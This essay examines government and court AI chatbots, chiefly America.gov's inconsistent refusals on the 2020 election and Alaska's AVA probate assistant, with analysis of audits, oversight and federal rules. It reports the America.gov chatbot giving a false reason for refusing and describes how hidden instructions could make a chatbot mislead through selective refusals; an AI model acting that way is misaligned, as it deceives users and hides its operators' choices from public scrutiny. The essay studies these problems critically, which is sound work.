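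On 30 September, different users got different answers to the same question. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz (2026) reports that the chatbot refused to answer that question at about 9.15 in the morning. It also refused an editor in New Jersey, but told a colleague in Arkansas that Joe Biden had won by 306 electoral votes to 232. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that the chatbot answered a question about voter fraud from the news agency AFP on the first day but refused the same question on the second. It still rejected Trump's claim that the country had suffered its worst inflation ever under Biden. By late that afternoon, Lotz was again receiving answers like those of the first day.

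### Why outsiders could not tell what had changed

Many people suspected that somebody in the government had ordered the chatbot to stop, and the timing makes this suspicion reasonable. Legum wrote that the chatbot had been "censored". Fortune's headline on the AP report, Weissert (2026), *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, blames the White House outright, but the report itself does not establish that anyone there intervened.

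The specialists Lotz consulted suggested several possible causes. The deployer might have added a line to the system prompt, its hidden standing instructions to the model, telling the chatbot to avoid certain subjects. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, thought the chatbot's guardrails, the rules limiting what it may discuss, might be aligning its answers with what the president or his party wanted. She also thought the variation might be a matter of probability.

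David Nesting, a former federal technology official, explained how that could happen. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a factual question that a model treats as borderline "too political" may get an answer one time and a refusal the next. He added that Gemini and Grok might treat the same question differently. The site also saves some answers and reuses them for up to two hours, so one user may see an old reply while another sees a new one.

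Chance explains the second day better than the first. If the chatbot had been refusing half of all such questions from the start, the probability that AP, Axios (where Lotz works) and AFP would all get answers at their first attempt would have been one in eight, which is too high to rule out chance. The three attempts also may not have been independent, because the site could have shown all three organisations the same saved answer.

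Saved answers cannot be the whole explanation. Any answer saved before Tuesday's first refusals would have expired long before Wednesday morning, so the chatbot must still have been producing both answers and refusals on Wednesday. Chance or a difference between the two models would produce that mix, but so would a new instruction that the models followed only sometimes or that engineers had applied to only some servers.

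Someone with access to the system could probably settle the matter in an afternoon by reading earlier versions of the system prompt and checking which model wrote each reply. An outsider can no longer test this, but could have asked one question several hundred times over the two days and looked for a sudden jump in the refusal rate. A jump would have been evidence that the system had changed, but would not have shown why.

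The GSA did not immediately respond when Axios asked about the guardrails. The chatbot replied that it could not "share or reconstruct internal instructions". The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate and reliable information, which is consistent with all of these explanations.

### What a published page makes possible

A government web page normally shows everyone the same words. If 10,000 people read a page containing an error and one reader in 1,000 knows enough to notice it, somebody almost certainly will, and a single correction will help all later readers. If a chatbot instead answers the same 10,000 people separately and makes the error in 5 per cent of its replies, only 500 people see it, and the chance that at least one of them would recognize it is about 39 per cent. The chatbot misleads far fewer people than the page, but its mistakes are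 much more likely to go unnoticed.

People can also catch an institution changing a published text. In 2025 a commission led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, issued a report that cited at least seven studies that did not exist. Ynet's *White House embarrassment* reports that the White House called this a formatting problem, and that the invented references then disappeared from the online version. The government announced no error, but reporters could compare the new version with the original. They could do the same with a chatbot's answer only if someone had saved the earlier reply.

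A fixed text also gives people something to cite. A woman who disputes a decision about her benefits can send the agency a link to a page and be fairly confident that the official who opens it will see what she saw. If she sends a link to a chatbot and the question she typed, the official may get a different answer. A screenshot like Moffatt's proves what the chatbot told her but not that the answer was the agency's settled position, and the agency could dismiss it as a stray result.

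America.gov's links partly make up for this loss, because anyone who follows one reaches a page that other people can also read. The links help less when America.gov refuses a question, because there is no answer for them to support.

People who phone a government office have always received private answers that vary from one clerk to another. Canada's tax agents, for example, often gave callers wrong answers. But managers who want thousands of clerks to stop answering a question must send them all an instruction, and any of them could object to it or show it to a reporter. A very small team can edit an AI system's prompt, and the change can reach every user the same day. This central control also lets a conscientious agency correct a mistake everywhere at once, which is an advantage over retraining a call centre.

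### Sincerity when leaders can edit the answers

Fricker's requirement of sincerity matters more here than it did with tax advice. A mechanic may know that a customer's brakes are sound and still sell her new ones. Testing his knowledge would not expose him, because he would give the right diagnosis in the test. Similarly, an examiner who found that America.gov answered 1,000 passport questions correctly would learn very little about how it handles facts that embarrass the president.

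Even if a machine cannot be insincere, as Bernard Williams thought, the institution that deploys it can be. If an official channel's answers count as the institution's assertions, as Air Canada's did, the institution lies when it uses the channel to tell people things the institution knows are false. Jennifer Lackey describes a tobacco company whose directors all know that smoking is dangerous but agree, for commercial reasons, to deny it in their advertising. A government that used a hidden instruction to make its chatbot repeat a known falsehood would be lying in the same way.

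Sincerity is harder to define for a government because its parts disagree. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes figures that contradict the president's account of inflation, though both belong to the executive branch. On Ludwig's theory, a group's statement is sincere if its members are jointly committed to acting on it. By that standard, the chatbot's first answer about 2020 was sincere, since the federal government treated Biden as president for four years. But a user can't tell from this whether to believe the next answer.

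For people who rely on an institution, a better test of its sincerity about a subject is whether its answers change when the evidence changes and stay the same when its leaders merely dislike them. America.gov did well on this test at first. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, quoted in The Straits Times, found that it generally gave evidence-based answers even when government records contradicted the administration. People rightly trust statements that go against a speaker's interests more, because the speaker had a reason not to make them.

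The answers deserve that credit only if the leaders knew about them and left them alone, and on the first day the leaders may not have looked. The refusals during the launch gave users a reason to doubt the chatbot's independence. However, the inflation answer and the return of the earlier replies suggest that any intervention was narrow or short-lived, since a determined censor would probably have been more thorough. Someone may also have restored the answers because the press had noticed.

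Leaders can mislead the public through a chatbot without making it state anything false. Suppose people ask it 20 factual questions about a president's record, and the true answers to 10 of them are flattering. If it answers those 10 and refuses the rest, every answer will be true, but a user who reads them all will think much better of the president than the evidence justifies.

Leaders can also change the sources. America.gov's health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Brown (2026) reports in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* that after the administration upended years of vaccine advice, many pediatricians felt they could no longer direct families to the CDC as a trusted source. Gounder, a physician, put 37 health questions to America.gov and found that it got some things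 right and others wrong. Using only official sources keeps out internet rumours, but it doesn't protect users when the official page is unreliable. A chatbot that followed this rule would pass on the revised vaccine advice and leave out the doctors who reject it.

The pediatricians could at least see that the advice had changed, because the CDC publishes it. They stopped recommending the source, and some began writing their own guidance. If the agency had given its advice only in private conversations, each doctor might have taken much longer to notice the change.

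Hidden instructions can serve a legitimate purpose, because an agency needs to be able to stop its chatbot from giving bad advice. Ynet, citing American and British press reports, describes a US government nutrition tool based on Grok that, in early 2026, suggested inserting certain foods rectally to absorb more nutrients. Ynet attributes this to missing guardrails. But an agency that can restrict its chatbot's answers can also suppress those that embarrass its leaders. Most users could recognize the nutrition advice as absurd, whereas a polite refusal to discuss an election looks like normal behaviour.

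### What a refusal tells the user

People draw conclusions from what they are not told. If a neighbour claims that the government abolished the state pension last month, a retired man can reasonably reply that he would have heard. In 2010 the philosopher Sanford Goldberg set out what must be true for such a belief to be well supported:

1. There is some source that reports on matters of this kind.
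2. The source reliably discovers and reports them.
3. Enough time has passed for it to have done so.
4. The person would have come across the report.
5. He has come across no such report.

The retired man depends on other people here as much as when he believes what they tell him, because he is relying on journalists and officials to have reported anything worth reporting.

A single website for all government services encourages this kind of reliance. Suppose the man thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a Medicare deadline has changed, and he asks America.gov how to enrol. If the chatbot mentions 95 per cent of real changes and never invents one, an answer that mentions no change should lower his estimate to about 1 per cent. Suppose instead that officials have told it to avoid unpopular changes, so it mentions only half of all real changes. The same answer, word for word, should then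 lower his estimate only to about 11 per cent.

An open refusal is better than a silent omission in this respect. Someone who reads that the chatbot does not discuss elections knows that she can't infer anything from its silence about them, because Goldberg's second condition is plainly not met. She can look elsewhere, but the man who got an incomplete answer about Medicare has no reason to.

What she can infer from a refusal depends on the chatbot's policy. If it refuses every question about elections, she learns nothing about the true answer from a refusal. But suppose it refuses 60 per cent of the questions whose true answers contradict the president and 10 per cent of the others. If she first thought both kinds of answer equally likely, a refusal should make her about 86 per cent confident that the truth contradicts him. Users of America.gov did not know the policy, so they would have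 inferred too little if they trusted the site while it was protecting the president, and too much if they suspected censorship when the refusals were random.

The chatbot also gave a false reason for refusing. It told Lotz that it answered only questions about government services and "official information", and that it did not provide "political commentary, including election results". But the National Archives, a federal agency, publishes the electoral votes from every presidential election, and the chatbot gave those figures to Lotz's colleague the same day. A user who took this explanation literally might conclude that the government has no official record of who won.

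### Whether an elected government may choose the topics

A government could reply that it is entitled to decide what its own website discusses, because voters chose the administration and not Gemini or Grok. A passport clerk who declines to talk about the 2020 election is doing her job properly, and the British government screens political rhetoric out of GOV.UK Chat without much complaint. Staff also cannot vet every sentence a chatbot writes, and a false official statement about an election could do more damage than no statement.

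American constitutional law gives this view considerable support. In Rust v. Sullivan (1991), the Supreme Court upheld rules that barred clinics in a federal family-planning programme from counselling patients about abortion. The majority reasoned that the government may pay for some kinds of advice and not others. It also thought that a doctor's silence would not mislead patients about whether abortion was an option, because the programme did not cover medical care after conception. Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, thought that what the clinics had to tell patients would lead them to conclude that abortion was nearly always an improper medical choice.

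Both sides of that argument thought it mattered how the listener would interpret the silence. The majority's reasoning works only if people understand the limits of the service. America.gov had no stable limits for its users to understand. It invited questions about anything in official sources, answered some about the 2020 election, and then refused the same questions, describing its scope in a way that its answers to other users contradicted.

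The argument from democracy has a similar weakness, because voters can approve or punish a government's choice of topics only if they can see it. An unannounced change hides that choice from them, whatever the motive. If the site published a rule that it does not discuss elections or impeachments, voters could judge the rule, and reporters could check that it was even-handed by asking about Bill Clinton's impeachment as well as Trump's.

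The right to choose topics also doesn't include choosing facts. On the first day, the chatbot called the Pentagon the headquarters of the Department of Defense, although Trump had ordered the department rebranded as the Department of War. Updating that answer could be ordinary maintenance, since a government has some power over what its departments are called, but it has none over who won the 2020 election or what caused recent warming. An official who changed the answers to those questions to suit the president would be using the credibility of the agencies that keep the records to contradict those records.

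Officials have a fair reason to keep some security rules secret, since publishing them might help people trick the chatbot, but a list of excluded subjects is not a security rule. Publishing that list, with the date of each change, would have let Lotz and her colleagues find out on 30 September whether the government had decided to stop discussing elections or the chatbot had become unpredictable.

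## Alaska's probate assistant and the checks that must stand behind an answer

Reporters and users discovered America.gov's inconsistencies only after its launch, but Alaska's state courts spent more than a year looking for faults in their chatbot before they released it. The Alaska Virtual Assistant, or AVA, answers questions about probate, the court process for passing on the property of someone who has died. According to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026), Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, normally wants new technology released once it basically works and improved later. She set a higher standard for AVA, saying "We need to be 100% accurate," because people who acted on a wrong or incomplete answer could badly damage an estate or a family.

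The National Center for State Courts, a non-profit organisation that advises American courts, provided an initial grant, and LawDroid built the chatbot. The courts hoped it could listen to a person's situation and offer guidance, as the staff of Alaska's family law helpline do. The team expected to finish AVA in three months, but it took well over fifteen. Aubrie Souza, a consultant at the National Center, attributed the delay to the work of getting the answers right.

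Every model the team tried made things up, although AVA was supposed to use only the courts' own material. When testers asked where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of a law school in Alaska, a state that has none. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice* reports that AVA also inferred incorrect legal principles in early tests. The invented law school was fairly harmless because anyone who looked for it would soon find that it didn't exist. A false legal principle is more dangerous because an heir could act on it for months before discovering the error.

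The team vetted AVA's source documents, and LawDroid's founder, Tom Martin, worked to make it answer only from those documents. They also removed its condolences because test users were tired of hearing that everyone was sorry for their loss.

Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers, confirms that the courts released AVA in January 2026. By then they had given up on matching the helpline, because Marz was not confident that a chatbot could do so accurately and completely. The Alaska Court System's question-and-answer page, *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, explains that AVA describes probate procedures and forms but cannot tell people what to do in their own cases. It warns that AVA "may make mistakes" and asks users to check the linked court pages. The courts had wanted complete accuracy but settled for a narrower service with a warning. The narrower scope probably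 protects users more than the warning does, because it keeps AVA away from the questions that depend most on individual facts.

### What 16 questions can show

To test AVA, the team wrote 91 questions, such as which form to use to transfer a dead relative's car. Team members put each question to AVA and judged the answer's accuracy and clarity. LawDroid then revised the system. Repeating this process took too long, so the team cut the list to 16 questions, according to NBC News, or 15, according to the podcast. The shorter list included questions AVA had previously got wrong, complicated questions, and basic ones that people might often ask.

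Martin put the computing cost of 20 questions at about 11 cents under one setup, so all 91 would have cost about 50 cents. The expensive part was having somebody who knew probate law read the answers. Other legal services face the same difficulty. *Validating AI Through Evaluation* (Porcaro, D'Antuono and colleagues, 2026) describes "enormous" pressure from funders and partners to adopt AI on legal information websites, while checking its quality remains a critical challenge.

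A short list of test questions can help show when an update has broken something. Martin expects to need regular checks, because AI companies keep releasing new models and retiring old ones. But a short list is a poor measure of overall accuracy. A chatbot that got 10 per cent of all probate questions wrong would still have a 19 per cent chance of answering all 16 of a random set correctly, compared with about one in 15,000 for a set of 91. AVA's questions were not chosen at random, and LawDroid had revised the system after seeing its answers to them, so AVA may do better on these questions than on new ones.

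No test can prove that a chatbot is 100 per cent accurate. To be 95 per cent confident that AVA's error rate was below 1 per cent, the team would have needed it to answer about 300 new questions without a single error.

### More trust and better-placed trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that institutions should not simply try to increase public trust. In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC and a 2013 talk, she said that trusting the untrustworthy is a mistake. People should aim to trust those who are competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand, and not those who aren't. For example, she might trust a schoolteacher to teach small children to read, but not to drive the school minibus.

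Surveys of trust don't capture this distinction. Langevin's *Who Governs Government AI?* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which 44 per cent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively and 47 per cent did not. Langevin worries that such doubts will slow the adoption of AI, and wants better safeguards to overcome them. On O'Neill's view, the doubts are a problem only if the government deserves more trust than it gets, and they are justified if it regulates badly.

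O'Neill is also wary of much that institutions do in the name of accountability. Targets and paperwork can distract people from their real work, as they seem to have done at Canada's tax agency, which put speed and punctuality ahead of accuracy. Publishing more information helps only if the people who receive it can use it to judge whom to trust. She recommends "intelligent accountability", in which people with enough independence and expertise examine the work and report on it in terms others can follow.

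### What accountability adds to a belief

Accountability can make wrong answers rarer, help people discover the ones that remain, and make someone responsible for them. Only the first two directly affect how likely a user's belief is to be true. Suppose AVA tells a widow that she can use a simplified procedure for her husband's estate, and she can't. Better testing might have prevented the mistake, and a lawyer reading transcripts might have caught it in time to warn her. An official who later apologises and refunds her filing fee treats her decently, but, as with compensation for wrong tax advice, this doesn't mean she had any better reason to believe the answer.

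Discovering errors helps later users because developers can then correct them. It can also give someone who has already received an answer better grounds for believing it. Sanford Goldberg, who analysed what people may infer from silence, gave an example in 2005. A guest glances into a fridge, sees a milk carton and tells another guest that there is milk. In this house the carton is usually empty, so the first guest's word is unreliable. But the host knows about the carton, is listening, and would speak up if there were no milk. Goldberg thinks the second guest can learn that there is milk, even if she doesn't know that the host would correct a mistake.

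One could reply that she learns it from the host's silence and not from the other guest. Either way, her belief is safe because of a third person. Goldberg argues similarly that small children, who believe almost anything, can still gain knowledge because the adults around them screen out much of what is false. In later work he says adults depend on their communities in the same way. People challenge false claims, speakers become more careful, and hearers benefit from monitoring they did not do and may not know about.

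This helps users who cannot check answers only if someone who knows the facts sees the answers and corrects mistakes in time. Normally, nobody monitors a chatbot's answers this way. Alaska's courts keep transcripts of AVA's conversations, which they "may" review, but the transcripts help protect users only if someone who knows probate law reads them. Users may not report mistakes either. In New York, very few users rated the answers they received, and the rest may have assumed that someone else would report any mistakes.

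Finding an error does not help the person it misled unless someone tells her. Suppose a chatbot answers 90 per cent of questions correctly, and its owner finds 80 per cent of the wrong answers and notifies the people affected within a month. Someone who knows this and has heard nothing after a month can be about 98 per cent confident in her answer. If the owner corrects the system without notifying anyone, her confidence should stay at 90 per cent.

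### Checks for each kind of doubt

A user may be unable to tell how often a chatbot is right, how its owner has configured it, whether a particular answer is true, or whether the institution stands behind that answer. Different checks address each doubt.

The institution can test the chatbot by topic and publish the error rate for each, because an overall figure can mislead the people most at risk. Suppose 80 per cent of probate questions are about forms, and the chatbot gets 95 per cent of those right. The rest are about the dead person's debts, and it gets only 70 per cent of those right. Its overall accuracy is 90 per cent, but someone asking about debts is six times as likely to get a wrong answer as someone asking about forms.

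An outside audit makes such figures more credible. *Audit Report for Nevada Self-Help Chatbot* (Porcaro, D'Antuono and colleagues, 2026) examined a chatbot for people in Nevada with family law or probate cases. Keith Porcaro's law class at Duke University carried out the audit with the state's court administrators. According to Duke Law's *Making AI Legal Self-Help Tools More Useful* (2026), the class rated the chatbot's answers in 1,462 user sessions on a five-point scale. It judged about 46 per cent "helpful and actionable", meaning they were correct and gave the user a next step. It judged about 1 per cent "harmful", meaning they were wrong or misleading and might hurt someone who followed them.

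This is much better evidence than a short list of prepared questions, because real users leave out facts and tell their stories in a confusing order. A single accuracy figure is not enough, because more than half the answers were neither fully useful nor harmful, and a court might accept many vague answers to avoid a few dangerous ones. Porcaro doubts that anyone has found the right balance of benefit and harm. He would compare a chatbot with other ways of helping people, which is fair, since someone without a lawyer may otherwise have to guess.

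The audited organisation may have some control over what the public learns. Legal Aid of North Carolina, whose chatbot Porcaro's class had audited earlier, generously authorised the release of its report. But if organisations can wait for the results before deciding, the public will see more favourable audits than unfavourable ones. They should agree to publication before the audit begins. Alaska's page for users mentions an outside audit and a published report only as steps the courts might take.

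A public change log that records every change to the chatbot's model, instructions and document collection lets a user see whether the last audit still describes the system she is using. The log should also list the subjects the chatbot refuses to discuss.

When the doubt is about a single answer, the most direct check is to refer the user to a person who can look at the facts of the case. That person has to know the subject, as the Canadian audit showed. The chatbot also has to refer users at the right time. If it does so only when they seem stuck, it will miss the widow who was given a confident wrong answer and thinks her question is settled. Courts could instead choose subjects, such as disputed wills, on which the chatbot always refers people to staff.

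Correction notices help people who have already received a wrong answer, but AVA's privacy rules make them difficult to deliver. The courts tell users not to enter their names or addresses, which is sensible when people are discussing a family's property, but a reviewer who finds a dangerous answer may then have no way to reach the person who received it. AVA could give each conversation a random reference number, and the courts could publish the numbers of corrected conversations. Users could then look up their own without revealing who they were, though they would have to remember to do it.

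A user may still doubt whether the institution stands behind what its chatbot told her. A named office gives her a place to report a mistake and ask for a decision, and a saved copy of the answer lets her prove what it was. AVA's users can take a screenshot or copy the text into a document, but anyone can alter a document, so a link to the courts' own dated copy would be stronger evidence.

The institution can also promise to stand by answers that users reasonably relied on. O'Neill says she trusts the shop where she buys her socks partly because it will take them back without asking questions, which makes the shop vulnerable to her. A court can't undo a wrong answer as easily as a shop can refund a pair of socks, but it could promise to excuse a late filing, where the law allows, if the user had followed a saved answer about the deadline.

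### What the rules ask for in late 2026

*Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) comes closest to this list. It is Recommendation 2022-3 of the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on their procedures, and it draws on research by Blank and Osofsky. It covers both simple tools with prewritten answers and tools that use AI. Agencies do not have to follow it.

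Federal agencies do have to follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. It gave agencies until April 2026 to document minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI or stop using it. The table compares the two documents.

| Check | ACUS recommendation | OMB rules for high-impact AI |
|---|---|---|
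| Named responsible office | None | An official signs to accept the risk |
| Error rates by topic | Periodic evaluation, but no published rates | Testing before and after release, but no published rates |
| Saved answers | A written record with date and time | None |
| Public change log | A searchable archive that explains updates | None |
| Outside audit | Evaluation by internal and external researchers | Review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system |
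| Correction notices | None | None |
| Handover to a person | When the tool can't answer or the user has difficulty | Human review of decisions made with AI, when appropriate |
| Promise to honour reliance | Agencies should consider one and announce their position | None |

Neither document recommends that agencies tell people when they have received a wrong answer. ACUS does recommend that an agency that reserves the right to depart from its tool's answers say so prominently, including in the user's written record. Such a notice would have warned the car salesman who used the IRS's tool that the answer might not protect him. But the recommendation is about honesty, and an agency could follow it fully while giving poor answers.

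The OMB memo is stricter about testing, but it may not cover most official channels. It defines high-impact AI as AI whose output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with significant effects, such as those on access to important government services. Its list of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact refers to an "agency decision or action". A chatbot that explains the rules mainly influences what the user does. If it wrongly tells a man he does not qualify for help with his rent, he may never apply, and there will be no agency decision to review. An agency could read the definition more broadly and include such a chatbot, and it will be harder to argue that America.gov is not high-impact once people can use it to apply for services.

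Agencies have reasons to read the definition narrowly. Under the memo, AI used to screen job applicants is presumed high-impact when it is a principal basis for a decision. But FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the federal personnel office thinks AI that helps evaluate applicants probably falls outside the category. The memo's definition of AI leaves out systems that only follow rules written by people, which seems to exclude the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant. The memo also exempts pilots of "limited scale and duration" without setting a maximum length. New York's chatbot, which was not subject to these rules, remained a pilot for more than two years.

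Langevin notes that the Biden administration's earlier memo required agencies to notify the public in plain language about AI that affected people's rights or safety, whereas the current one only calls for consultation and feedback. Agencies have also been slow to comply with such rules. Langevin cites a 2023 study in which researchers could verify fewer than 40 per cent of the actions that earlier federal AI policies required. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford concluded in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (October 2026) that the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency had not met even the current administration's minimal standards. Members of the public can do little about this, because the OMB memo creates no rights for them.

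OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) told agencies to set up ways for "agency users" of language models to report outputs that break its principles. That phrase seems to mean staff, though the people who ask an official channel questions will see far more of its mistakes than staff will.

The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains when agencies must preserve what an AI system produces. An output probably becomes a federal record if the agency saves it in its own system and uses it for official business, but using AI does not in itself create one. An answer to the public in the agency's name ought to qualify, though the guidance mainly discusses staff who use AI in their own work. It also lets agencies destroy some short-lived records once the agency no longer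 needs them, even though a user may need the conversation for much longer.

The European Union's rule is much narrower, but it covers companies as well as governments. Under Article 50 of its AI Act, people must generally be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the article has applied since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Houthoff's *AI Act* explains that the article covers ordinary customer-service chatbots, even those that do not count as high-risk.

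This disclosure has some value as a defeater, because a user who learns that she is talking to software should stop assuming that it has a clerk's training and access to her file. But most people who use a chatbot already know what it is, and the notice contains no information about its accuracy. The Act's stricter duties apply to high-risk systems, and an amending regulation in July 2026 postponed many of them. Houthoff lists December 2027 as the main new deadline and August 2030 for high-risk systems in the public sector. Even then, the duties probably won't apply to a chatbot that only explains rules, because they are aimed at uses such as deciding who receives public benefits.

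### Who checks the auditors

Users cannot check the auditors either. Someone who can't tell whether a chatbot has described probate law correctly also can't tell whether Porcaro's students graded its answers correctly, or whether a professor who vouches for the students is right. Adding auditors may only lengthen the chain of guarantees, and O'Neill warned that a longer chain is no better unless it ends with somebody trustworthy.

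The chain ends when a person who knows probate law compares an answer with the law. Hardwig made the same point about experts. On Goldberg's view, the user's belief can be well supported because such people are doing their work, whether or not she can identify them. This answers the objection for anyone who thinks warrant can depend on facts outside the believer's mind. A strict reductionist will still want the user to have her own reason to think the work is good.

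If independent checkers who compete with each other have all examined a chatbot closely and agree that it is good, their agreement is evidence that a layperson can use. She may know no probate law but still understand that a newspaper gains by exposing a bad chatbot, that the court gains by exposing a bad newspaper story, and that an auditor would be embarrassed to have missed what either of them found. New York had some of this rivalry. Reporters published the chatbot's false answers, and the Comptroller later challenged the city's accuracy figures.

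Agreement among auditors is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three auditors has a 30 per cent chance of missing a serious fault. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is under 3 per cent. But if 20 of those 30 percentage points come from a shared weakness, such as relying on the same out-of-date guide to the law, the chance that all three miss it is about 20 per cent, and hiring more auditors who use the same guide will not reduce it.

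Checkers also need access to a chatbot's transcripts and instructions. Outsiders can question the chatbot themselves, but they usually need its owner's help to see this material. Duke Law's *AI Audits and Access to Justice Practicum* invites courts and legal organisations to apply as partners. This gives students material that a reporter would struggle to get, but it also gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the people they audit.

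Competition is weakest on obscure subjects. America.gov attracted national reporters within hours because it contradicted the president. Alaska has fewer than 750,000 people, and only a small share of them deal with an estate in any year. Few reporters will spend a week testing answers about probate forms. The courts will probably have to arrange and pay for the checking themselves, which makes the checkers less independent.

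They could reduce this problem by publishing each audit's questions, answers and grades, with personal details removed. Any probate lawyer in Alaska could then recheck a sample. If an auditor had graded one answer in ten wrongly, a lawyer who rechecked 30 at random would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake. An auditor who expected such rechecks would have good reason to grade carefully.
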